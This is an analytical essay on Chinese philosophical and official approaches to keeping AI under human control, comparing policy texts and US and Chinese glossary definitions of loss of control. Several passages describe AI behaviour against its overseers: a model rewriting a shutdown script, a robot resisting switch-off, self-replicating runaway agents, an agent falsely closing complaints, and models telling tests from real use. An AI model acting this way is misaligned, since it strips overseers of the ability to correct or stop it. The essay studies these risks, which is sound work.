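Confucius called the "village worthy", whom everyone takes for a good man, a thief of virtue. Kim and Strudler consider the objection that robots would all be like him because they have no feelings. They reply that his real fault is pretending to have feelings, and that robots need not pretend. This reply would count against the emotional rebukes that Zhu and colleagues describe. For control, however, a machine's feelings matter less than how it acts when it could get away with disobeying.

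### Where the proposals weaken control

Some of the proposals would give machines reasons or opportunities to escape correction. Liu wants a robot to assign a negative value to damage to itself. This would help it avoid hazards such as falling down stairs, but it would also give the robot a reason to prevent being switched off if it counted that as damage. Liu also thinks robots with suitable roles and preferences could conceivably join an uprising against injustice, which would require them to decide for themselves which human authorities were unjust.

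Liu argues more broadly that machines far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival unless designers also make them morally superior. Zhao Tingyang would advise the opposite, because he thinks values make a powerful machine more dangerous. Liu rejects one virtue, filial piety, as unsafe because a robot devoted to its designer as a child is to a parent could endanger everyone else.

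Kim and Strudler think that giving robots rites rather than rights would reduce the risk of robots dictating to people or fighting them, because the language of rights makes people and robots adversaries. Like recognizing a robot as a second subject, giving it rites might help only if the robot cared about its standing.

They also allow a robot to rank above people if it is more competent and more committed to creating value for everyone involved. Their example is a robot managing workers in an Amazon warehouse. They say that people should voice objections if its authority becomes illegitimate, but do not explain how the workers would remove a manager that disagreed. This principle could hasten the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because merit would be a reason to promote a machine each time it became better than its human supervisor.

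Bell and Wang take loss of control more seriously. In an interview with the Center on National Security (2020), Bell worried that advanced AI could make people its slaves instead of serving them. According to Zhu, Bell and Wang expect only ethical dilemmas in the short to medium term, but think that in the long term people will need "a strong and capable pro-human organization" to stay in charge. They therefore reject Marx's expectation that the state will wither away. They would rather entrust this task to the Chinese Communist Party than to Silicon Valley, because the Party is supposed to serve the people, while the companies seek profit.

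Treating machines as slaves puts the safeguard outside the machine, which helps if nobody can tell whether the machine is virtuous. But calling a machine a slave does not make it obey, and a government that used AI to run the country could become dependent on it. In *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Angle would prefer an approach based on care, reciprocity and growth. Applied to machines, that approach would favour the companionship Song describes over slavery, but it would not settle who may switch off a companion.

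Zhu doubts that people will keep treating machines as tools even if philosophers tell them to. A robot that works with autistic children often has to seem human to do its job. Parents and medical staff may then defer to it and supervise the treatment less closely. As one remedy, Zhu considers letting robots deliberately fail or refuse some tasks so that people notice the robots' limits.

Bell and Wang's discussion of self-driving cars contains a more useful idea for control. If only considerate drivers set their cars to give way, reckless drivers will take advantage of them, and the considerate drivers will learn to be selfish. Bell and Wang therefore want deference (*rang*, 让) to be the default for all cars. AI companies that insist on human approval face similar pressure from their rivals, so a rule of deference would probably last only if it bound every company.

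### Whether a machine can be cultivated

Confucians expect practice to change a person, as learning to greet his grandmother changes a boy, and this is their answer to the problem of the disloyal minister. The *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic, says that a good person is watchful over himself even when alone. A machine with that disposition would keep to its role when nobody was checking.

Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, asks whether "Confucian AI" is an oxymoron. Confucius said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use, and a program that follows rules of virtue seems to be such a tool. It has no character to develop and no real relationships through which to develop one. Seok cites Sor-hoon Tan, who regards the lack of human relationships as a critical limitation of current AI.

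Seok replies that a machine could learn virtue in its roles. Today's chatbots usually treat their users as anonymous. Developers could instead train a system as a particular person's adviser or companion and let it form habits that suit the relationship. Seok admits that this would be very difficult, but virtue is difficult for people too, and even Confucius's best student could keep humaneness in his heart for only three months.

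This does not fully meet the objection. Mencius thought that cultivation works because people are born with the beginnings of virtue, such as compassion, and Liu accepts that robots are not. Xunzi's account is more promising, since he thought human nature was bad and compared moral education to steaming and bending warped wood. But his pupils had to live among other people for decades, which gave them a reason to learn to get along and gave others time to judge the result. A company can train a system in months and run thousands of copies before anyone has seen how it behaves with power.

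Learning can also undo good habits. Zhu and colleagues imagine a woman called Tina who buys a companion robot programmed with some general obligations. As the robot gets to know her, it may refine or even drop them. After a year with the forgetful son, the care robot could likewise learn that a good carer in this family covers for him.

Cultivation describes the right disposition but doesn't show whether a machine has it. The idea of being watchful when alone suggests a test in which engineers lead a system to believe nobody is watching, then see whether it accepts a shutdown. But some models can tell a test from real use, so passing would not prove that a system has the disposition. Bell and Wang avoid this problem because they want the machine to be a vessel, or tool, which is reasonable as long as people can still stop using it.

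### Replies in mainland journals

A brief search of mainland journals found no replies to these proposals, but it was too limited to show that none exist. Chinese scholars have discussed related questions, for example in the dispute over Fang Xudong's obedient companion robots.

*道德关怀范围的持续扩展* (Yang Tongjin 杨通进, 2020), a mainland article that predates most of this work, reaches a conclusion similar to Liu's by a different argument. It describes moral progress as a widening of concern from the family to all of humanity, and then to animals, plants and nature. In Yang's view, robot ethics continues this widening by including robots among the things people can treat well or badly, and social robots with moral functions also count as moral agents.

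Yang calls a moral agent a *daode xingweiti* (道德行为体), roughly an "entity that performs moral acts". This avoids the word *zhuti* ("subject"), so a Marxist who thinks that only practice can produce a moral subject might accept Yang's term for a care robot and still hold the son responsible for the lie.

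## Human control in Chinese official documents

Chinese officials call AI a tool and insist that it must be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Since 2023, state bodies have also described AI agents as a new kind of subject and warned that AI might try to seize control from people. The documents differ widely in who issued them and whom they bind.

The terms "people-centred" (*yi ren wei ben*, 以人为本) and "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) recur in these documents. In June 2019 a government committee of experts from universities, research institutes and companies issued *Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. "Safe and controllable" was already one of its eight principles, and the committee also called for harmony between humans and machines.

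### The right to halt a system

The same committee went into more detail in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under the heading "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), the document treats control mainly as people's right to refuse an AI service, to stop dealing with a system whenever they like, and to halt it at any time (随时中止). The same sentence ends with the words "always under human control".

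The committee also called humans the 最终责任主体, the ultimate *zhuti* of responsibility. *Zhuti* is the philosophical term for a subject, but official Chinese also uses it for any party involved in something, such as a company or a regulator. In practice, the phrase means that some human has to answer for what an AI system does.

The Norms do not assume that AI systems will always remain under human control. Suppliers should prepare emergency procedures and plans for compensating losses, and be ready at any time to help others intervene in a system. Developers should "gradually" (逐步) make their systems verifiable and predictable, which implies that the systems were not yet so. But the committee had systemic faults in mind, and did not discuss a system that works well and resists being halted.

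Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the Norms specify no enforcement method or punishments. A company that sold a system nobody could halt would break the Norms but face no penalty under them.

### The same words in diplomacy

China addressed its next major statement to foreign governments. According to Xinhua (2022), it submitted a position paper on the ethical governance of AI to a meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva on 16 November 2022, where its ambassador said that AI must be "safe, reliable, controllable". This paper is separate from China's paper on autonomous weapons. AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), an entry in an online archive of AI policies, summarises the ethics paper as calling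 for accountability and for human control in research and development. The position paper sets out China's views for other states and creates no duties for Chinese companies, although the archive lists it as "enacted".

Di Toro quotes a passage on the need for governments to pay attention to possible "worst-case scenarios". She also compares the paper with the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which give humans a unique moral status of primacy. The Chinese paper is "people-centred" but does not mention human primacy. "People-centred" therefore seems to be about whose interests AI should serve rather than who controls it.

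The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) again uses the exact words "always under human control," this time in a list of tasks for developers (研发主体), who should also make AI easier to explain and predict and improve the quality of their data. The Initiative does not mention the right to halt a system. An engineer who can explain exactly why a program is spreading may still be unable to stop it.

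The ministry proposed grading and testing risks, responding to them quickly, and using AI to guard against AI risks. It also wrote that some of these risks are hard to foresee (难以预知). The Initiative is a proposal to other states, and China still supports it. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) shows that the country submitted the text to a United Nations panel in November 2025.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, was blunter than the official documents when he addressed the Security Council in July 2023. MIRI quotes him as saying that regulation must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". This asks for more than the right to stop AI in the 2021 Norms, because people could have that right without being able to use it.

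### A new kind of subject

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute that used two different words for AI agents in 2024, wrote a year earlier that AI had brought a "new subject" (新的主体), the *rengong zhineng ti* (人工智能体), or AI agent. Its report on the ethical governance of AI, *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (2023), defines the term in two parts.

- 能在一定条件下模拟人类进行自主决策: it can, under certain conditions, make autonomous decisions in imitation of humans
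- 与人和环境开展交互的技术体: it is a technological entity that interacts with people and the environment

CAICT probably meant *zhuti* in a weaker sense than would a philosopher who believes that only humans can be subjects. In the same report, it also uses the word for regulators and for companies that innovate. A few lines after the definition, it lists several questions now attracting attention, including whether an AI agent becomes a "social subject" (社会主体), whether it is conscious and what its legal status is. It would be odd to leave these questions open after declaring AI a subject in the full sense, so "a new kind of actor" may be the safer translation.

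Even so, CAICT distinguished AI agents from the tools of the industrial age, which people could see, understand and control. An agent learns by itself, is hard to explain and may create uncontrollable (不可控) ethical risks. Decisions that people used to make with a machine's help are passing to agents, leaving humans "outside the decision loop". This distinction is close to what Yang Qingfeng later called the technical rupture between tools and agents.

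CAICT also uses instrumental language in its report, where it says that AI ethics requires the technology to be safe and controllable and requires humans to take responsibility at every stage.

One of its cases shows that human control can fail even when a machine has no ambitions of its own. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and braked. It then dragged her underneath as it began a safety routine for pulling over to the side of the road, and nobody stopped it in time.

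CAICT recommends four levels of oversight, from simpler procedures for harmless applications to a possible ban on deploying systems with unacceptable ethical effects. Its report has no legal force, but it describes rules that do, such as the ethics review measures that ten government departments issued in October 2023. These measures require experts to conduct a second review of highly autonomous decision systems that will be used where safety or health is at risk. Beijing's health commission also drafted a rule in 2023 that would bar AI from replacing doctors or writing prescriptions automatically.

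### AI that seizes control

In September 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity, known as TC260, published a framework for AI safety. Its English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists implementing the 2023 Initiative as one of its purposes. The entry reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Ethical Risks (Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future)* explicitly warns that AI could acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans".

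The self-aware machine in this list would be familiar to Zhao Tingyang, but TC260 did not make self-awareness a condition for the other items. The committee classified the whole danger under ethics and described it as a future risk, so a company reading the framework in 2024 could have put off addressing it.

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin 2025) reports that research organisations and leading companies helped to draft it. According to SESEC, the new version divides risks into finer categories, introduces principles for grading them and adds measures covering a system's whole life cycle. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang 2025) calls the first version a static list by comparison.

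Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in version 2.0 of the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's constant concern with what information people can read. They treat the framework as evidence of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Until the following summer, it was harder to tell whether the country's leaders agreed with them.

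### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He said that AI should become humanity's "trusted tool" (可信工具) and must always be under human control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under control. Near the end, he spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控).

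The official English version states that "with AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must" constantly refine these measures. The Chinese sentence links the two more closely through the construction 越……越, meaning that the faster AI advances, the more promptly the measures must improve. This wording implies that a safeguard that is adequate today may be inadequate next year.

Xi spoke of AI as more than a tool. He began by asking how humans should get along with machines once machines start to think, using a verb (*xiangchu*, 相处) that people use for neighbours and colleagues, not tools. He also wanted humanity's common values to shape the values of AI, which suggests that AI has values.

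In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had already raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Arcesati cautions that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, and she sees no clear sign that the leadership worries about misaligned AI as international safety researchers do. The best hint of such a worry is that Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

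Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his speech. Leaders used to mention it near the end of theirs, if at all. Lu thinks Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind, and have begun to talk differently as the models approach the frontier. She leaves open whether action will follow.

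Xi did not define *shikong*, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no standard definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes two senses, and Xi's phrase covers both. In the first, a thing no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose command over it. A lift that skips the third floor is out of control only in the first sense, since the caretaker can still switch it off.

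### Rules since the speech and shortly before it

The most important recent text for companies is a set of trial measures on the ethics review of AI, which the industry ministry and nine other government departments issued three months before the speech (Yao, 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*). The draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other developers to set up review committees or pay for outside ones. The committees had to confirm that a technology did not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Party.

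Dai Yibin 戴益斌, a philosopher at Shanghai University, explained the draft to newspaper readers in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025). Reviewers would concentrate on five things, including whether a system was 可控可信, "controllable and trustworthy", the same four characters used in the 2021 Norms. The Norms carried no penalties, but under the draft a committee would have to check this requirement before a project could go ahead. Developers would also have to keep logs so that, if something went wrong, investigators could find the faulty step and the person responsible.

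At the time of the conference, the Cyberspace Administration published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, with a section on respecting different countries' models of governance. An AI law may follow. Sun Xiaoxia 孫笑俠, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, writes in *中國人工智能立法* (2026) that China has committed to moving ahead with a draft. Sun separates *neng* (能), the ability to do things, from *zhi* (智), the judgement to do them well, and considers a system with much ability and little judgement more dangerous than the reverse. The landlord's agent from the discussion of Marxism is a good example of the more dangerous kind.

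Sun would leave responsibility mainly with developers, deployers and users, and warns against treating AI as a subject too early just because it is powerful. If the law one day gave highly autonomous systems a limited personality, it would be for the practical purpose of assigning liability, as with Duan Weiwen's quasi-subject. Sun also thinks "risk anxiety" should not dominate the law, because people tend to imagine bias, unemployment and superintelligence all arriving together.

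| Document | Issuer and force | What AI is | What could go wrong | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | government expert committee; no penalties | something people use and answer for | people cannot refuse, leave or halt it; systemic faults | right to halt, early warning, emergency plans |
| Position paper, 2022 | foreign ministry; statement to other states | a disruptive technology | unspecified worst cases | ethical rules, accountability |
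| Global Initiative, 2023 | foreign ministry; proposal to other states | a technology its developers must control | risks that are hard to foresee | testing and grading of risks |
| CAICT report, 2023 | state research institute; no legal force | a "new subject" that decides autonomously | humans outside the decision loop | four levels of oversight |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | standards committee; guidance | a system that may come to act for itself | AI copies itself and seizes control | technical safeguards, later for the whole life cycle |
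| Xi's speech, 2026 | head of state; political direction, not law | a "trusted tool", but also a thinking machine | *shikong*, undefined | laws, monitoring, warning, emergency response |
| Ethics review measures, 2026 | ten government departments; trial regulation | a technology under review | harm to life or to the Party-led order | review committees, logs |

### Echoes of the philosophers

The official document closest to the philosophers' views is an essay published in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, two days before Xi's speech. *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), or "Let technology forever remain a tool of humans", written under the pen name Wen Ping 文平, calls the machine an objectification of human powers that should not be alienated into a force ruling over people. It adds that AI is still materialised labour, however large the model. Both claims are consistent with the views of the Marxists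 who write about the power loom.

Wen Ping also draws on the classics, citing the distinction in the *Book of Changes* between the Way (*dao*, 道) and the implement (*qi*, 器) and concluding that the Way should govern the implement. Wen Ping then quotes Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel as a reminder to humans not to become tools themselves. Seok used the same line to ask whether a machine could ever be virtuous.

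The essay warns of a gradual danger in which algorithms decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor question them. People then lose their *zhutixing* (subjectivity) and become data points. The essay does not describe AI trying to escape human control. The remedies it proposes are laws, ethics reviews, accountable companies and better public understanding of AI.

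None of this shows that the philosophers influenced the Party. The essay names Marx, Xi and several classical authors but no living philosopher. The journal routinely uses Marxist terms, so Wen Ping and the Marxist professors could easily have written the same sentences independently. Xi's description of AI as the crystallised wisdom of all humanity is not evidence of influence either, though it resembles Liu Fangxi's idea of a social brain.

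Di Toro finds Confucian echoes in the 2021 Norms, which refer to harmony and friendliness between humans and machines and call for people in AI to practise self-reflection. The reference to harmony may have a more recent source. Di Toro mentions that President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and officials had been using the word for years before anyone drafted norms for AI.

CAICT's footnotes are firmer evidence that at least one state institute had read the philosophers. The institute cites a 2017 article by Duan Weiwen for its point about humans outside the decision loop. It also cites a paper from the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* on whether technology is neutral, and reports the dispute without taking a side. However, it does not cite Duan for the idea of a quasi-subject, and it gives no source for calling AI agents a new subject.

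### Do officials assume that humans will stay in control?

Human control in these documents can be read as an assumption, since a tool has an owner who is in charge, or as a requirement that might not be met.

The wording slightly favours the second reading. Officials write that developers must "ensure" (确保) control and that AI "should" (应当) become a trusted tool, which suggests that control could fail. But "ensure" is so common in Chinese official prose that its use here is weak evidence.

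Chinese officials plan for failure, which suggests that they do not assume humans will keep control of AI. The 2021 committee wanted emergency procedures, TC260 described AI seizing control, and Xi asked for early warning. In its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT told industry that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that testing was getting harder.

The same person can use both ways of talking. In an interview with People's Daily (2026) about Xi's question on thinking machines, Zhu Konglin 朱孔林 said that AI is changing from a passive tool into a machine that makes decisions and produces results people cannot fully predict. Zhu also called it an unshakeable rule that AI always serves people and never dominates them. The second statement does not contradict the first if it is a rule, though it would be a mistake if it were a forecast.

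The first reading still fits some of the remedies. The right to halt a system at any time is useful only if the system actually halts. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote a shutdown script even though the researchers had the right to switch it off. The Norms should also require developers to show that a system will stop when told to, even when stopping would prevent it from finishing its task.

Emergency response has a similar weakness, because it depends on speed. Suppose a runaway agent copies itself to new servers and the number of copies doubles every ten minutes. Monitors raise the alarm after half an hour, when there are 8 copies. If an official then takes an hour to approve a shutdown, there will be 512. An early-warning system therefore needs someone with the authority to act on a warning at once.

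The term "human control" also does not specify which humans have control. The 2021 Norms give the right to halt a system to "humans" (人类) in general, and only the right to leave an AI service clearly belongs to the individual user. If a ministry kept a system running that most of its users wanted to stop, the system would still be under human control.

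## The parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms

Xi Jinping called for measures against *shikong* (loss of control) without defining it. By then, Chinese and American experts had each published a definition in glossaries they planned together but wrote separately. The glossaries came out of a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different countries. Its hosts are the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing.

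### How one planned glossary became two

The talks began in October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped to set them up while at Brookings, feared an arms race in which each country built military AI without knowing what the other intended. In the Brookings webinar transcript *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), he recalls that the two teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. He found these especially useful because a government that thinks its rival is unaware of the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety too. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, where Bing Song works, funded the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

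The participants soon noticed that they had no shared definitions for their terms and set up a working group on terminology. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 in common, as Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports. In September 2023 the group discussed the 25 shared terms and still planned to publish a joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023).

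The teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024. They compared the definitions their own governments' agencies had published, rather than looking for wording both could accept. Each team released its own glossary on 30 August 2024. Brookings (2024) published the American one, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is the English version of the Chinese one.

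A joint text might have taken much longer. Xiao Qian 肖茜, the deputy director of CISS, pointed out in the webinar that five nuclear powers had needed ten years of difficult talks to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Separate texts also show disagreements that a compromise would hide. Dong Ting 董汀, a member of the Chinese team, said that part of the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

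The American and Chinese glossaries are parallel rather than agreed, but Xu (2025) describes the result as "a shared glossary" in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*. Readers who accept this description will assume both countries mean the same thing by "loss of control".

The teams turned to AI risks in Munich in February 2025, where they proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them (summarized in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)). Brookings added nine terms to the American glossary on 15 March 2025 and a tenth on 20 January 2026. The tenth was probably loss of control, because Tsinghua CISS published its own entry on that term the same day.

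The American glossary's definition of existential risk includes events that don't threaten extinction, such as lasting harm to a fifth of humanity or the loss, even temporary, of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment. On the population test, an event that permanently harmed everyone in China, about 17% of humanity, would be catastrophic but not existential. Zhao Tingyang and Zeng Yi write about something much worse, the end of the human species.

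Dong thinks countries also compete through their choice of words. In an essay for Tsinghua CISS, she argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, while China calls AI safety a global public good.

### Five terms compared

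| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent weapons | no definition of the weapon, only of intelligence in unmanned systems: how complex a mission and setting they can handle, and how independently of humans | weapons whose AI, sensors and automation let them decide, recognise, track and attack to some degree by themselves; humans should be able to intervene |
| Autonomous weapons | weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override them | no single definition; countries should ban "unacceptable" ones and regulate "acceptable" ones |
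| Meaningful human control | operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a well-tested weapon | humans confirm at critical points, such as verifying a target and before a strike |
| Trustworthy AI | AI that fits society's core values, limits harm and justifies people's reliance on it; the definition is still "a work in progress" | people-centred AI that is transparent, predictable, fair and reliable, and always under human control |
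| Loss of control | humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | an AI system does not run according to human-intended goals, or humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene |

The Americans could often quote Pentagon documents. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed war games for the dialogue, said in 2025 that the Americans were still waiting for comparable public documents from China. The Chinese experts drew on diplomatic papers, national standards, military dictionaries and other scholars' work. Brookings says none of its definitions is official, and the Chinese team presents its own as interim.

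Some terms have no exact counterpart. For the Americans, a "decision point" is a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The closest expression the Chinese team could find was 定下决心, which refers to the commander making up his mind.

"Meaningful human control" is a scholarly term in both countries. The American definition comes from a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Chinese text translates the term as 有目的的人类控制, "purposeful human control".

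Human control can be meaningful under one definition but not the other. Suppose an operator has to approve 600 strikes in an hour, or one every six seconds. A human confirms every strike, as the Chinese team requires, but nobody can make an informed decision about a target in six seconds. Now suppose a ship's captain checks that no aircraft are nearby, then switches on a well-tested system to shoot down incoming missiles for the next ten minutes. Her control may well be meaningful by the American definition, although nobody confirms the individual shots.

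The two glossaries also differ on what makes AI trustworthy. The Americans treat a user's trust as partly psychological and note that there is no method for measuring it. The Chinese team makes human control part of the definition, so a system that worked perfectly for years but could not be switched off would not count as trustworthy, though it might under the American definition. The Chinese entry also limits transparency to what does not harm national interests.

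### Five marks of an unacceptable weapon

China's government had already told other states which autonomous weapons it wanted to ban. The Tsinghua CISS glossary quotes a 2022 Chinese working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, which lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon.

1. **Lethality:** it carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes in the mission or controls it at any stage.
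3. **No way to stop it:** once someone has activated it, nobody can end its operation.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it carries out its task whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions in ways that people did not predict.

An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control and be able to follow the laws of war. The paper opposes a general ban because it could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It also says that autonomy poses no humanitarian problem when it plays no part in killing, as in a reconnaissance drone.

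The English version of the glossary changes the meaning in two places. It translates 无法终止性, the impossibility of stopping the weapon, as "irreversibility", which suggests irreparable damage. The Chinese text also says that humans can halt an acceptable weapon at any time (随时中止, the same words as in the 2021 Ethical Norms), but the English version requires only that the weapon allow human intervention. A drone whose operator could change its route but not call it back would meet the English requirement.

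The proposed ban is narrower than it sounds, because the wording implies that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. Few generals would want such a weapon, since it might kill their own soldiers. A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which makes 16 combinations, and only one of them meets the definition of unacceptable. In seven of the others nobody can stop the weapon, so it doesn't count as acceptable either and falls into neither of the paper's two categories.

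Of the five marks, evolution is the closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Chinese diplomats had already proposed banning machines that develop beyond what their makers predicted, but only if the machines also had the other four marks.

### Humans as "primary agents"

The Chinese team's entry on intelligent weapons describes intelligence as an extension and development of human capabilities. Marxists who regard AI as an objectification of human powers would agree. The English version also calls humans "the primary agents of military and intelligent activities" and says they should retain the ability to intervene when weapons become more autonomous.

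The Chinese text calls humans the *zhuti*, or subject, of military and intelligent activities (军事活动和智能活动的主体) and gives the weapon no share in that role. Since humans are also the subject of "intelligent activities", even the intelligence that a weapon displays is theirs. The translator added the word "primary" in "primary agents", which suggests that there are secondary ones, perhaps the weapons. The translator also chose "retain", but in Chinese, humans "should have" (应拥有) the ability to intervene, which doesn't imply that they already have it.

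The Chinese sentence is therefore a more cautious claim than some of the philosophers make. Yuan reasoned that because humans are subjects, AI could not rule them. The glossary team infers only that people ought to be able to intervene, so engineers still have to build weapons that let them. A soldier who fires a missile with no radio receiver is the subject of that attack, in the philosophers' sense, but can't call the missile back.

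The emphasis on people has a famous precedent in Mao, who wrote in 1938 that weapons matter in war but people decide the outcome. The entry doesn't mention him, and its footnote credits the "basic logic" of intelligent weapons and the views of Chinese scholars over the previous 20 years.

The Americans reach a similar position without a word for "subject". Their entry on command and control defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do, and control as the act of telling them. A person or a system may exercise control on a commander's behalf without holding that authority. An American officer could therefore say that an AI system controls a squadron of drones and mean only that it passes on a human's orders. This might alarm a Chinese colleague who had learned that AI must always be under human control.

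### Two definitions of loss of control

"Loss of control" has become a legal term as well as a philosophical one. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill by two US senators and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Yet Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write about loss of control at length do not first define control. Mueller and Snell tie control to setting and achieving goals.

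Li Qiang 李强, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry for Tsinghua CISS, starts with control, which he says requires the ability to assess a thing clearly and to correct the process it is going through. His definition includes both senses of *shikong*: a system does not work as people intended, or people can no longer command it. The American team includes only the second sense and mentions misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes.

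The landlord's AI agent from the discussion of Marxism shows how the Chinese and American definitions of loss of control differ. Its owner wanted repairs, but it began closing complaints without sending a plumber. It was out of control from that day under the Chinese definition, but under the American one only when it copied itself to another server, where the engineers could no longer direct it.

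The wider definition lets people raise the alarm while they can still switch the system off. But it also covers a chatbot that gives someone the wrong train time, because that chatbot fails to do what people intended. If one term covers both this and human extinction, an official can't tell from it how fast to act.

Li's entry broadens the term further to include loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as when terrorists learn from an AI system how to make or use them. English speakers usually call this misuse, because the system may be doing exactly what its user asks. The English translation mistakenly says that terrorists may succeed "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese.

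Li cites the 2025 safety framework, which describes a self-aware AI competing with humans for control, but neither his definition nor the American one includes self-awareness. People who disagree about whether AI could ever be a subject can therefore use either definition. A Marxist and a reader of Zhao could agree that a particular system was out of control, even if the Marxist thinks AI can never be a subject and the reader of Zhao fears that it could become one.

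Neither definition covers the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because each is about a single AI system. Gradual loss of control could happen even if every owner could still switch off their own system.

Li also borrows two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if, besides paying or equipping it, it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. It has "effective control" of particular acts if it gave direct orders for them. Li suggests putting an AI system in the place of the armed group. The landlord would then have had overall control of his agent, since he paid for it and gave it its task, but not effective control of the copying, which he never ordered.

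These tests are better suited to assigning responsibility than to measuring danger. They concern orders already given, whereas engineers facing a runaway system need to know whether it will obey the next order. The test of effective control could also let the owners of the most autonomous machines escape responsibility, because they give the fewest orders. That would conflict with the Chinese glossary's entry on controllability, under which accountability rules should ensure that a human is always the final subject of responsibility (最终责任主体).

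### One word for safety and security

Chinese speakers use the same word, *anquan* (安全), for safety and security. In English discussions of AI, safety usually means preventing a system from doing harm by accident or through its own behaviour, while security means protecting the system, or the country, from an enemy.

Translators don't always choose the same English word for a Chinese term. In the Tsinghua CISS glossary, *anquan* becomes "safely" in the passage about acceptable weapons and "secure" a few pages later, although both passages come from the same working paper. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", becomes "controllably" in one passage and "manageable" in the other.

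The distinction between "AI safety" and "AI security" disappears in translation from English into Chinese. Foreign Policy published Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), and CISS later republished it with a Chinese translation that uses 人工智能安全 for "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI safety and security". In the English version, Xiao Qian writes that mutual distrust has begun to extend into AI security, citing examples including American restrictions on Chinese robots and a Chinese warning about a back door in Anthropic's Claude. A reader of the translation could take the same sentence to mean that distrust has spread to AI safety, where she hopes the two countries will cooperate.

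This causes trouble because safety and security can require opposite actions. If Chinese engineers discovered a phrase that made many companies' models ignore an order to stop, safety would require them to tell the Americans at once so that everybody could fix the fault. But they might keep quiet for security reasons, since a rival who knew the phrase could use it against Chinese systems. A joint promise to cooperate on AI *anquan* would leave it unclear whether they should disclose the phrase.

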